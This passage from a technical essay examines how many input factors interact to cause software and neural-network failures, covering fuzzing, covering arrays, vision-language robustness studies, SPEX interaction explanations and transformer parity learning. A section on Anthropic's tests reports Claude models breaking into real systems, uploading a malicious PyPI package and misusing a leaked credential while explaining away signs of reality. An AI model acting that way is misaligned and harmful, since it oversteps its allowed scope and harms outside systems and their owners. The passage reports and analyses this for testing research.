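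Böhme and Falk explain this by the fact that some bugs are much harder to find than others. For a single bug, doubling the number of machines roughly doubles the chance of finding it, until finding it is almost certain. But if some bugs are thousands or millions of times rarer than others, each doubling finds only a few more bugs. They simulated 1,000 bugs whose chances of being found by one machine in the available time were 2^−X, with X spread evenly between 0 and 32. With this distribution, the first doubling, from one machine to two, finds about 23 more bugs. Later doublings find about 31 each, whether from 1,000 machines to 2,000 or from a million to two million. When all the bugs were equally likely to be found, finding linearly more of them no longer required exponentially more machines.

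The same growth would appear in a program with equal numbers of triggers at every interaction order. With on/off factors, adding one factor to a trigger makes it half as common, so doubling the number of inputs tested would reveal triggers about one order higher. The program's recorded failures would always seem to have a maximum order, which would rise slowly with more testing.

Böhme and Falk did not count factors, however, and a bug can be rare without depending on many of them. A fault that occurs only when a 32-bit number has one particular value appears on about one random input in 4.3 billion. NIST would count that number as a single factor, while a tester who lists each bit separately would count 32. The fuzzing results are therefore evidence that programs contain bugs over a very wide range of rarity, with no sign of a sharp cutoff, but they are only indirect evidence about how many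 factors those bugs involve.

### How coverage feedback shows partial progress

The fuzzers in this study were grey-box fuzzers, which add code to the program to record which branches each input reaches. A black-box tester doesn't have this information. When an input reaches a new branch, the fuzzer keeps it and changes it further. Böhme and Cadar (2020), in a magazine article also called *Fuzzing*, describe how this feedback lets the fuzzer get gradually deeper into the code.

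An example fault in NIST's guide shows why grey-box fuzzing works. The program first checks whether the pressure is below 10 and, only if it is, whether the volume is above 300. The fault occurs when both are true. A black-box tester can't distinguish an input with low pressure and low volume from any other passing test. A grey-box fuzzer detects that this input reached a new branch, keeps the low pressure, and then only has to find a high enough volume.

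Suppose a fault lies behind 20 nested conditions, each of which requires one of 1,000 on/off factors to have a particular value. Random testing needs about a million inputs to satisfy all 20. A fuzzer that always takes the input that has got furthest and changes one factor at random needs roughly 10,000, because about ten of the 20 factors start with the wrong value and each takes about 1,000 attempts to correct. This is the same advantage as in the earlier example of a system whose output showed how many required values were right. If the program instead combined all 20 factors into one number and compared it with a stored value, there would be no intermediate branches to reach, and the feedback would be useless.

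Feedback reduces the computing effort needed for new discoveries, but that effort still grows exponentially. Böhme and Falk's main results, which show this growth, all come from grey-box fuzzers, which use feedback. In a preliminary experiment with up to 32 machines, they compared black-box fuzzers, grey-box fuzzers that each kept their own collection of useful inputs, and grey-box fuzzers that shared one collection. Sharing led to far better code coverage as machines were added. Without it, the grey-box fuzzers gained little more from extra machines than the black-box ones did.

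### Four incidents in Anthropic's tests

NIST's table covers only conventional software, so it provides no direct evidence about how many factors interact when a neural network fails. A recent set of AI incidents shows how hard it would be to extend the count to neural networks.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test gave a model a fictional scenario and asked it to retrieve a secret from a target machine. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked a password or key, which the model used to get into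 a security company's database.

Even compiling the list of incidents took more than one attempt. Anthropic's initial search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of tests that also had internet access. The fourth incident was discovered in August, while staff were gathering transcripts for an outside investigation. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

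Anthropic names the configuration error as the immediate cause and believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. It also identifies two problems in the models' behaviour, biased reasoning (explaining away evidence that their surroundings are real) and recklessness (being willing to risk harm to finish the task). Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no definitive root cause, but it thinks that leaving out some training exercises on respecting boundaries probably contributed to Mythos 5's behaviour.

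Tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. According to Anthropic, none of them had combined mixed signals about whether the environment was real with a task that had no intended solution within its permitted scope. Anthropic later built simulated tasks with this combination, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Anthropic cautions that the automated auditor running these tasks was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the figure doesn't show how often it would happen in real use.

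Anthropic also replayed parts of the original transcripts with small changes. More evidence that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to say so but did not clearly change what it did. Telling it explicitly that a host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. Reminding it which systems were in scope made it stop immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder came last, and in 40% when it came three turns earlier.

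The assessment describes several conditions: the open connection, the false statement about internet access, the missing rules on scope and the absence of the usual safeguards. Counting them would not give an interaction order, because Anthropic did not remove each one in turn and rerun the whole test to see whether the behaviour disappeared. The replays began partway through, after the model had already chosen much of its course, and they measured changes in probability rather than passes and failures. The incidents also involved four different models, which did not all behave the same way. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, and attacked it.

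## Experiments that change several inputs of a neural network at once

Researchers have also run controlled experiments on neural networks, changing each factor alone and then several together to see when the answer becomes wrong. Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) did this with image and text classifiers in *TestifAI*, and could predict average accuracy under three or four changes from tests with only one or two. Wan and Wang (2026) looked at individual questions in *M3-Test*, and found many that networks answered correctly in every test of a single change but incorrectly under a combination of two.

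### Questions that pass every single change

Wan and Wang tested four open vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The models (BLIP-2, LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL) have 2.7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model received 1,500 questions from three public datasets, along with altered versions. Wan and Wang altered images with blur, noise, JPEG compression, or a change in brightness or contrast. They altered questions with typing errors, letters replaced by those on neighbouring keys, characters confused as in a poor scan, odd spacing and punctuation, or random capitals.

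Each kind of change had four strengths, so every question had 20 altered images, 20 altered texts and 400 joint changes that combined one of each. Including the original, there were 441 queries per question and about 2.6 million across the four models. The text edits did not change numbers, negations or question words, and two people who checked 300 edited questions judged that all had kept their meaning.

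Wan and Wang then kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in their original form and under all 40 single changes. At least one joint change caused a failure on 155 of 540 such questions (28.7%) for Qwen2.5-VL and 170 of 658 (25.8%) for Qwen3-VL. However, only about 0.5% of the joint queries on these questions failed for Qwen2.5-VL, and about 0.4% for Qwen3-VL. The share of affected questions was 21.3% for LLaVA and 61.4% for BLIP-2, although only 145 questions qualified for BLIP-2.

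The failures were concentrated on certain questions. Qwen2.5-VL had 1,111 joint failures across 540 questions. If these had occurred independently, about 87% of the questions would have had at least one, but only 155 (29%) did, averaging about seven each.

In one case, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "Black". It gave the same answer when Wan and Wang applied the weakest blur to the image, and when they applied the second-weakest scanning errors to the text. When they applied both changes together, it answered "Brown". The model answered this question correctly under all 40 single changes and every combination of two full-strength changes, but failed under four of the 16 combinations of blur and scanning errors.

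A question that passes the strongest combinations can therefore still fail under milder ones. There are 25 combinations of two full-strength changes, one for each pair of kinds. Of the questions that passed all 25, 14.1% for Qwen2.5-VL and 11.4% for Qwen3-VL still failed under some other joint change. More than half of those Qwen2.5-VL questions failed when full-strength image changes were combined with text changes one step weaker. One reason is that a stronger change does not include the weaker ones. The typing errors at strength four may affect different words from those at strength three, and the image may get brighter at one strength and darker at another.

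Some of these failures could be due to chance, because Qwen2.5-VL sometimes gave different answers to identical inputs even with random sampling turned off. Wan and Wang therefore reran all 2,209 joint failures of the two Qwen models and an equal number of passing queries on the same questions. About 90% of the failures recurred, while only 0.3% of the passing queries for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.6% for Qwen3-VL failed on the rerun. If we count only questions that failed again while their original and single-change answers stayed correct, the shares of questions missed under the strongest combinations fall from 14.1% to 13.2% and from 11.4% to 9.4%.

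Grading is a larger source of doubt. A small language model graded most answers, and a single wrong grade can make a question count as affected. Wan and Wang rechecked 71 failures from questions that had failed only once and found that 57 (80%) were valid. Such questions are the most vulnerable to grading errors, but most affected questions failed at least twice.

### Which combinations to test first

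Few evaluators can run 400 joint queries for every question. Wan and Wang compared several ways of choosing 25 queries, measuring the share of affected questions found with each.

| Order of the joint tests | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43% | 44% |
| Covering array for pairs | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Order learned from the other three models | 80% | 80% |

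The learned order ranks the 400 joint changes by how often each had caused failures in the other three models, on different images, with the most frequent first. The tester fixes this order before seeing any joint result from the new model, so the testing is non-adaptive. The improvement comes from knowing where similar models fail, and it is largest when few queries are available. Ten queries in the learned order found about 70% of affected questions, compared with about 30% for the strongest changes. But collecting the other models' results took more than 300,000 queries, so the method makes most sense for a developer who already has such results from earlier models.

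Covering arrays did worse because of how Wan and Wang divided the input into factors. They used four factors, which were the kind of image change, its strength, the kind of text change, and its strength. The smallest suite that covers every pair of values has 25 tests, since the five kinds of image change and five kinds of text change alone form 25 pairs. But the change from "Black" to "Brown" needs four values in the same test, blur at strength one and scanning errors at strength two. A covering array for pairs includes blur with strength one, and blur with scanning errors, but usually in different tests.

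Each pair of kinds occurs in exactly one of the 25 tests, at one of 16 possible pairs of strengths. A covering array therefore has about a one in 16 chance of containing a given failing combination. This question has four failing combinations, all of blur and scanning errors, so the array has about a one in four chance of containing one of them.

The tester could also list just two factors, the altered image and the altered text, each with 20 versions. The same failure then has interaction order two instead of four, and covering every pair of versions takes all 400 possible tests. A limit on interaction order, such as the six that NIST suggests for software, therefore means little until the tester defines what counts as one factor.

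Covering arrays beat random tests, so coverage was of some use. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared 295,624 test suites for ordinary software and found that the share of value combinations a suite covers predicts how well it detects faults. But none of the 64 covering arrays that Wan and Wang tried did better than testing the strongest changes first, on any of the four models. The strongest combinations also include every pair of kinds, and they use all 25 tests at full strength, where failures are more common.

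### How two harmless changes add up

Two changes that are harmless alone can cause a failure together if each one brings the model closer to a wrong answer. In *VLTest*, Duan, Lin and Yang (2026) measured how often this happens by testing four inputs for each suspected failure: the original, the image change alone, the text change alone, and both changes together. They counted a failure as joint only if the model answered the first three correctly. In one example, they changed the shading of some doughnuts and reworded "What color are the donuts?" as "Which color do these donuts have?". The model answered "brown" to the first three inputs and "yellow" to the fourth.

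For models that report the probability of each answer, Duan and colleagues calculated a margin, the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong answer the model eventually gave. Suppose the margin is 3 for the original input and falls to 1 under either change alone. Each change subtracts 2, so both together should bring the margin to −1. If the model then gives the wrong answer, they call this an additive failure. If the model fails even though the separate effects would have left the margin above zero, they call it an interaction failure. Of the 84,768 joint failures they could classify, 83.5% were additive and 16.5% were interaction failures.

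A tester who sees only passes and failures cannot distinguish an additive failure of this kind from a conjunction of two factors. The margin gives partial feedback, like the feedback that made search easy in the earlier example of a system that counted right values. A tester who could see each change shrink the margin would know to try the changes together. But Duan and colleagues calculate the margin against a particular wrong answer, which they learned from the joint failure itself. Someone still searching for a failure would have to watch the margins for many possible wrong answers.

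If effects add up, two small changes should also be able to replace one large one. *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a search for changes that stop four models from locating objects in images. In several configurations, changing the image and text together was at least as effective as changing either alone, with smaller edits to each.

### Predicting average accuracy from simpler tests

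TestifAI predicts a model's accuracy over a whole test set. The user picks three kinds of change, such as blur, brightness and zoom, each with strengths from 0 to 5. This gives 216 settings, of which one has no change, 15 have one, 75 have two and 125 have three. TestifAI measures the model's accuracy at the 91 settings with at most two changes and predicts it for the other 125.

Arif and colleagues tried this on five tasks: recognising handwritten digits, classifying small photographs, detecting objects in driving scenes, recognising traffic signs, and deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. They also ran every setting in full to compare the predictions with the true accuracy.

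They start from the simple rule that the accuracies multiply if the changes act independently. If a model is right 90% of the time under one change, 80% under a second and 70% under a third, the rule predicts 72% under the first two and 50.4% under all three. This works only if the model is almost perfect on unaltered inputs. The model for driving scenes is right on only 82.2% of them. Two changes that had no effect would leave its accuracy at 82.2%, but the rule predicts 67.6%. A corrected rule divides the accuracy under each change by the original accuracy, multiplies these ratios together, and multiplies the result by the original accuracy.

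A chi-squared test shows whether the measured results for two changes differ from the rule's predictions by more than chance would explain. Because changes often affect each other, TestifAI trains a random forest of 100 decision trees on the results for one and two changes, and averages the trees' predictions. The forest learns how accuracy depends on the strengths of the changes without assuming that accuracies multiply.

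Arif and colleagues report an error of less than 7% in aggregate accuracy, with 60–80% fewer model runs. Skipping the settings with three changes avoids 58% of the runs, and on most tasks they avoid more by ending a test once its running accuracy has settled. The prediction was within ten percentage points of the true accuracy for more than 90% of the 216 settings, but these include the 91 settings the forest was trained on. The error in average accuracy was larger, up to 10.9 points, over the settings where all three changes had at least strength three, none of which were in the training data. With four kinds of change, the forest was trained on only 171 of 1,296 settings and had a similar average error.

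These predictions are reliable only if tests with two changes show how the network behaves with three. The email assistant from the first section passes every test with one or two factors on, so a forest trained on those tests would predict that it passes with all three. A random forest also can't predict an accuracy lower than the lowest in its training data, so it will overestimate accuracy if three strong changes do more damage than any two. Arif and colleagues acknowledge that TestifAI can mispredict effects that appear only with three or more changes, and suggest adding a few tests with three changes. They do not claim that TestifAI certifies robustness.

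In a follow-up, *TESTNAV*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) ran all 1,296 settings of four input changes on an image task, a language task and two code-writing tasks. They looked for the settings with the best trade-offs between reducing accuracy and keeping the inputs similar to the originals. On one code-writing task, 18 of the 24 best settings under one measure of similarity combined three or four changes, as did 11 of the 30 best under another. Testing only one or two changes at a time would have missed these settings.

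Average performance sometimes differs from what the separate effects of each input predict. In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) gave five OpenAI models 164 programming problems under 27 prompts, which varied the output format, persona and urgency. GPT-4o-mini solved 73.2% of the problems when the prompt combined JSON output, an expert persona and moderate urgency, 12.2 points below the 85.4% predicted by adding up their separate effects. GPT-4.1 and its smaller version showed no such pattern.

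This shortfall reflects the loss of the gains from the separate changes. With all three combined, GPT-4o-mini's score was almost as high as with none of them (73.8%). The prediction also depends heavily on this starting score, because the formula adds the three single-change scores and subtracts the starting score twice. If the starting score was two points too low by chance, all eight predictions for GPT-4o-mini were four points too high.

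### Averages and individual questions

Wan and Wang's data show that average accuracy can be predictable even when individual failures are not. Half of their single changes alter the image and half alter the text, while joint changes alter both. If the two effects add up, accuracy should fall twice as far under joint changes as it does on average under single ones. For Qwen2.5-VL, accuracy falls by 2.09 points under single changes, from 71.47% to 69.38%. Doubling that fall gives a predicted accuracy of 67.29% under joint changes, and the measured accuracy is 67.28%.

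| Model | Original accuracy | Single changes | Joint changes, predicted | Joint changes, measured | Questions that pass all single changes but fail a joint one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 41.33% | 40.00% | 38.67% | 38.58% | 61.4% |
| LLaVA | 69.13% | 67.90% | 66.67% | 66.63% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 71.47% | 69.38% | 67.29% | 67.28% | 28.7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 75.60% | 74.28% | 72.96% | 72.96% | 25.8% |

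The prediction is within a tenth of a percentage point for all four models, although many questions fail only under joint changes. Those failures barely move the average because they are a small share of all queries, and other results offset them. Some questions that fail under a single change pass under a joint one, and a question that fails under each of two changes separately counts as only one failure when both are made together.

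Wan and Wang illustrate the difference with four questions, shown here for two imaginary models.

| Question | Image change | Text change | Both changes, model 1 | Both changes, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | pass | pass | **fail** |
| 2 | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| 3 | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| 4 | fail | fail | fail | fail |

Both models have 50% accuracy in every column, so no calculation from the average accuracies can distinguish them. Question 1 is the only one that passes both single tests, but model 2 fails it under the joint change.

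Training a separate predictor for each question would not solve this. A question that passes its original test and all 40 single changes provides only passes as training data, so a random forest trained on those 41 results would predict that all 400 joint changes pass. For Qwen2.5-VL, that prediction would be wrong for 155 of the 540 questions. The order learned from other models does better because it uses those models' failures, but it still misses about a fifth of affected questions in 25 queries. Confirming that a question passes all 400 joint tests requires running all of them.

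The same gap appears with single changes. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, altered each image in 27 ways, such as shifting it by a few pixels or rotating it slightly. Across five open models, 4–9% of the alterations changed the answer, but 23–52% of the images had at least one changed answer. GPT-4o changed its answer after 8% of sideways shifts, and on 19% of the images. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports changed answers on 37.6% of images for a similar set of alterations. These figures measure instability rather than failure, because a changed answer is not necessarily wrong.

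### Small models, mild changes and few factors

Wan and Wang's largest model has 8 billion parameters, and TestifAI's classifiers each do a single task, but joint failures also occur in larger models. Duan and colleagues found 112 to 176 per 1,000 joint queries, depending on the task, in the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, which was 20–29% fewer than in the 8-billion-parameter version. Two commercial models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had 122 to 194 per 1,000. These rates are much higher than the 0.5% in Wan and Wang's data, partly because VLTest generates many variants of each input and concentrates on promising combinations. They don't measure how often users would encounter such failures, and the commercial models date from 2024 and 2025.

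The changes in both main studies imitate ordinary blur, poor lighting and typing errors. Nobody trained the models in these studies to hide a behaviour behind a trigger, so the results don't show whether similar tests would find such a behaviour.

Wan and Wang also combine at most one image change with one text change, so they could not have found a failure that needs three changes. TestifAI combines up to four changes. Neither study can show how often 10 or 20 factors interact to cause a failure.

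Even for two changes, the share of affected questions depends on how much the evaluator tests. With three kinds of image change and three of text change, an average of 16.4% of the Qwen2.5-VL questions failed under some joint change, compared with 28.7% in the full set of five each. More kinds of change would probably raise the figure further. Each strength also has only one random version, so a question that passed every test might still fail with a different typing error. Adding a third part to the input, such as an attached document with 20 versions, would create 8,000 three-way combinations per question, or 12 million queries per model for 1,500 questions.

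## Measurements of how many parts of a prompt interact in a language model

The experiments in the last section combined at most four changes per input. Researchers who try to explain a language model's answer to one prompt work with far more factors, because they count every word or sentence as one. They mask some of these parts, replacing each with a placeholder, and record how the output changes. A 1,000-word prompt has 2^1000 possible masks, so researchers have to find the combinations that matter by testing a small sample of masks.

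### A prompt as a sum of parities

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, illustrate the problem with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Suppose a model scores how positive the sentence is, and produces these invented scores:

| "never" | "fails" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | +3 |
| kept | masked | −1 |
| masked | kept | −3 |
| masked | masked | +1 |

Let a be +1 if the prompt keeps "never" and −1 if it does not, and let b do the same for "fails". The formula a + 2ab reproduces all four scores. The product ab is a parity of two parts, written with +1 and −1 instead of 0 and 1. Its weight is the average of the score times ab over the four rows, (3 + 1 + 3 + 1)/4 = 2. The same calculation for b alone gives (3 + 1 − 3 − 1)/4 = 0. So "fails" has no weight of its own, although masking it always changes the score by four points, and an explanation that credits each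 word separately cannot express this effect.

Any function of n masked parts can also be written as a weighted sum of parities, one for each of the 2^n sets of parts. This sum is the function's Fourier transform. The degree of a parity is the number of parts in it, and a function is sparse if only a few weights are large. The variance of the output is the sum of the squared weights, excluding the constant term. In the example, the variance is 1² + 2² = 5, so the single-word term accounts for 20% of it and the pair for 80%. An explanation's faithfulness is the share of the variance it reproduces.

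### How SPEX finds the large weights

Calculating one weight exactly requires all 2^n masks. SPEX (Spectral Explainer) estimates the large weights, assuming that there are only a few.

The method first defines eight imaginary switches and assigns each part of the prompt a random selection of them. A part stays in the prompt if an odd number of its switches are on. The 256 possible settings of the switches produce 256 masks, nearly all of which keep about half of the parts. Under these masks, every parity of parts equals a parity of switches, and there are only 256 parities of switches. The 2^1000 weights therefore fall into 256 bins, and the model's answers reveal only the total in each bin. If few weights are large, many bins contain just one large weight.

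SPEX then works out which set of parts that weight belongs to. It repeats all 256 masks with a fixed selection of parts switched from kept to masked or from masked to kept. A weight changes sign if the selection contains an odd number of the parts in its parity, so each selection answers one yes-or-no question about the set: whether that number is odd. For a parity of parts 3, 40 and 77, switching parts 3 and 40 leaves the sign unchanged, while switching only part 77 flips it.

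The selections come from a BCH code, a kind of error-correcting code, so decoding the pattern of signs gives the set even if the small weights in the same bin make some signs wrong. With the paper's settings, the basic decoder succeeds if the number of parts in the set plus the number of wrong signs is at most five. It can therefore tolerate three wrong signs for a pair, but none for a set of five. A refinement that also tries changing the least certain signs recovers some sets that the basic decoder misses.

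The decoder can't reliably separate two large weights in the same bin, so SPEX runs this procedure under three independent wirings. Weights that share a bin under one wiring will probably be in different bins under another. After identifying a weight, SPEX subtracts it from its bin under each wiring. This may leave another bin with a single large weight, so SPEX continues until it finds no more. The weights it found form a surrogate, a short formula that predicts the output for any mask.

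The design needs roughly 3 × 256 × 5 × log₂(n) queries, or about 38,000 for 1,000 parts. The actual number is 43,008, because BCH codes come in fixed sizes and the one for this length needs 55 reversals. Identifying one of the roughly 8 trillion possible sets of five parts takes at least 43 yes-or-no answers, so 55 is close to the minimum. The design is non-adaptive, so all queries can run at once. At one cent each, they would cost about $430 for a single prompt.

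### How much a few interactions explain

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 160 film reviews and on 100 questions from each of two reading-comprehension sets, DROP and HotpotQA. Each part was a word in the reviews and DROP, and a sentence in HotpotQA. DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify sentiment, scored the reviews, and the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 answered the questions. For the questions, the output measured how likely the model was to repeat its original answer after masking. Kang and colleagues measured faithfulness on 10,000 new random masks per prompt. The table compares SPEX with the better of two methods that credit each part separately.

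| Task | Parts | SPEX | Separate credit | Parities in the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 150 |
| Reviews | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 82 |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 77 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 36 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 108 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 73 |

For reviews of more than 1,000 words, about 80 parities reproduce 71% of the variation, which is very few for a function with at least 2^1024 possible inputs. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), a more recent study of fine-tuning, also found that a small fraction of interactions in language models are large and most are close to zero.

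Kang and colleagues set the decoder's limit to five parts because, they say, most of the large interactions involve fewer than five. The decoder therefore cannot return a larger set, so SPEX's results cannot show how common larger interactions are. The remaining 29% of the variation in long reviews could come from many small weights, interactions among six or more words, or errors in the estimated weights.

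Their results for short prompts are better evidence because, with 8 to 15 parts, they could fit every interaction up to a chosen order without relying on the decoder. The table gives the faithfulness of these fits.

| Parts that may interact | Reviews (words) | HotpotQA (sentences) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| up to 2 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| up to 3 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| up to 4 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

For short reviews, interactions of up to three words explain nearly all the variation. For HotpotQA, interactions of up to four sentences leave 16% of the variation unexplained, although a person needs at most three sentences to answer each question. Part of that 16% may be estimation error, but how many sentences a reader needs is a poor guide to how many interact in the model.

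HotpotQA's annotators marked the sentences needed for each answer. In one prompt of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction that SPEX found was between exactly the three marked sentences. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) questions this kind of comparison because the annotators only listed sentences, whereas SPEX's output describes how parts of the prompt combine. Agreement with the list shows that SPEX found the right sentences, but it doesn't show that the model combines them the way SPEX's surrogate does.

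SPEX can also help to explain a known mistake. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. Asked whether it is true that one should not pull the lever, the model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a four-way interaction between "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley" that pushed the model towards the wrong answer. These words are typical of the original puzzle, and Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may be overfitted to it. This analysis needs only black-box access, but the output must include the probabilities of "true" and "false", which not every provider reveals.

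### Fewer queries with ProxySPEX

Three months later, much the same team published *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a method that needs less computation. They noticed that large interactions tend to be hierarchical. If three words have a large joint weight, pairs of those words usually do too. For 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images, they listed the sets of parts with the largest weights, then removed one part at a time from each set. The smaller set was also on the list more than 80% of the time.

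ProxySPEX queries the model with random masks and fits gradient-boosted trees to the answers. These are decision trees added one by one, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. The weights of the parities can be calculated exactly from the finished trees, and keeping only about 200 of these weights loses almost no faithfulness. Butler and colleagues tried one setting with no limit on tree depth, so ProxySPEX is not restricted to interactions among at most five parts.

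It matched SPEX's faithfulness with about a tenth of the queries. Including fitting time, it was about three times as fast on the film reviews and five times as fast on the captioned images, where each query is slower. Its explanations were 15–25% more faithful than those of a method that credits each part separately. With so few queries, SPEX often did no better than that simpler method.

The saving depends on the hierarchy. Butler and colleagues built an artificial function from ten random parities of five parts each, with no weight on any smaller set, and the trees did worse on it. A tree grows by splitting on one part at a time. No single split makes a five-part parity more predictable, as with the coin-toss result for parities in the first section, so there is no basis for choosing the right part.

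### Why these methods miss rare triggers

The two methods look for large weights, but a conjunction of many parts has only tiny ones. Let a and b again be +1 for a part that is kept and −1 for one that is masked. The function that is 1 only when both are kept is

(1 + a)/2 × (1 + b)/2 = 1/4 + a/4 + b/4 + ab/4.

With k parts there are k such brackets. Multiplying them out gives 2^k parities, one for each subset of the parts, and each parity has weight 2^−k.

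| Parts in the trigger | Parities | Weight of each | Share with more than five parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1/4 | 0% |
| 5 | 32 | 1/32 | 0% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1/1,024 | 38% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about one in a million | 98% |

For a trigger of 20 parts, SPEX's decoder could not return 98% of these parities even if it could detect them. Removing the limit would not help, because a weight of one in a million is far too small to stand out from the others. ProxySPEX has the same problem, even though a conjunction is as hierarchical as a function can be, with equal weight on all its subsets. Its trees need examples that contain all 20 parts, and a random mask produces one only about once in a million times. Even SPEX's 43,008 queries would have only about a 4% chance of including such an example.

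A surrogate can also have high faithfulness and still miss a trigger. Suppose the output normally has a variance of 1, and a trigger that occurs in one of 1,048,576 cases raises the output by 10, or ten standard deviations. The trigger adds only about 10²/1,048,576, or 0.0001, to the variance, so a surrogate that ignores it completely could still have a faithfulness of 0.9999.

The methods also examine only parts that are already in the prompt. A prompt that contains the whole trigger makes the model fail before any masking, and masking cannot add a required word if one is missing. Masking can reveal failures that depend on the absence of something, such as a warning in the instructions, if few enough parts are involved for random masks to produce the combination.

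SPEX and ProxySPEX are therefore tools for explaining an output, but the halving search described earlier is a better choice after a failure with a long trigger. It would find 20 required words out of 1,000 in about 200 queries, because it tests prompts close to the failing one. SPEX and ProxySPEX use random masks that remove half the words, so almost none of the resulting prompts fail.

All the weights are averages over texts with about half their words or sentences missing, and few users send such texts. Choosing the masks differently could change both the weights and the typical order. Each surrogate also describes only one prompt, so the results for 360 prompts do not limit what the model does on another.

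### Why transformers find parities hard to learn

Testers would have less to worry about if training rarely produced behaviour that depends on many parts of a prompt jointly. Much of the research on this question concerns the sensitivity of transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. A function's sensitivity at an input is the number of parts that would each change the answer if flipped alone, and its average sensitivity is the mean over all inputs. A parity of 20 parts has an average sensitivity of 20, because flipping any part changes the answer.

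*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains why transformers struggle with parities of long inputs. A transformer averages information from different positions, so changing one of n parts moves the average by only about 1/n. To turn such a small shift into a different answer, the network can use layer normalisation, which divides its internal values by their spread and so magnifies tiny differences when the spread is nearly zero. But a slight change to the weights moves the spread away from zero, and the magnification is lost.

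Hahn and Rofin prove that a transformer computing the parity of a long enough input is fragile. An arbitrarily small random change to its weights makes its average squared error about as large as if it always answered halfway between yes and no. Such solutions are isolated points, which training is unlikely to find. In their experiments with inputs of 4 to 30 bits, this fragility grew steadily with length for parity but hardly at all for three less sensitive functions.

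They also trained transformers on part of the table of a random function of ten bits, using 128, 256 or 512 of its 1,024 rows. The networks' predictions for the remaining rows gave a less sensitive function than the true one. Hahn and Rofin use the identity that average sensitivity is the sum of the squared Fourier weights, each multiplied by its degree. A bias toward low sensitivity is therefore a bias toward low degree, which is consistent with Kang and colleagues' measurements.

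The difficulty disappears when the network can write down intermediate results. A transformer that outputs the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on, only has to combine two bits at each step. Hahn and Rofin found no comparable fragility with this method, even for inputs of about 300 bits. Their theorem covers a single answer produced in one pass, so it does not apply to models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

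### Parities that networks do learn

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of network, including transformers, on parities of two to four bits out of 10, 20 or 30. Every kind learned them within 100,000 training steps on at least some attempts. For a parity of k bits out of n, the number of steps grew roughly like n^k, up to a constant factor in the exponent. At a rate of n^k, learning a parity of 20 bits out of 1,000 from random examples would take about 10^60 steps, which is infeasible.

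For most of the training, the error stayed at the level of guessing, and then it dropped suddenly. Barak and colleagues show that the training signal was gradually strengthening the weights on the right bits during this plateau, so the networks were not searching at random. An evaluator who tested only the outputs at that stage would have seen no sign of this progress.

In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained small transformers on parities of half the input bits. With 8,000 examples, they learned a parity of eight bits out of 16 and answered correctly on inputs they had never seen. With 240,000 examples and proportionally more training, they learned ten bits out of 20 but reached only 70% accuracy on 11 out of 22. When the number of training steps was fixed, more data could reduce accuracy. On nine bits out of 18, accuracy was 76% with 8,000 examples and 50% with 80,000, because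 the more varied data slowed learning. Simpler networks without attention learned 11 bits out of 22 from about 80,000 examples.

Noise strengthens transformers' preference for simple functions. According to *Trapped by simplicity* (2026), transformers generally fail to learn random k-juntas from noisy inputs, because the best rule for predicting the noisy data tends to be less sensitive than the true function.

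*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with probability 1, a transformer with random weights has, at every sufficiently large input length, some inputs on which flipping any single bit leaves the answer unchanged. A parity has no such inputs, whether it involves all the bits or only a few, so a random transformer almost surely does not compute one at every length.

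But the same theorem also rules out the function that copies the first bit, which transformers learn easily at ordinary lengths. Kövér and colleagues acknowledge that their result may take effect only at lengths longer than any used in practice. Their experiments offer more direct support. Both random and trained transformers had sensitivities heavily skewed towards zero, and transformers trained on the parity of all bits failed to reach the right pattern.

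### A rare trigger counts as simple

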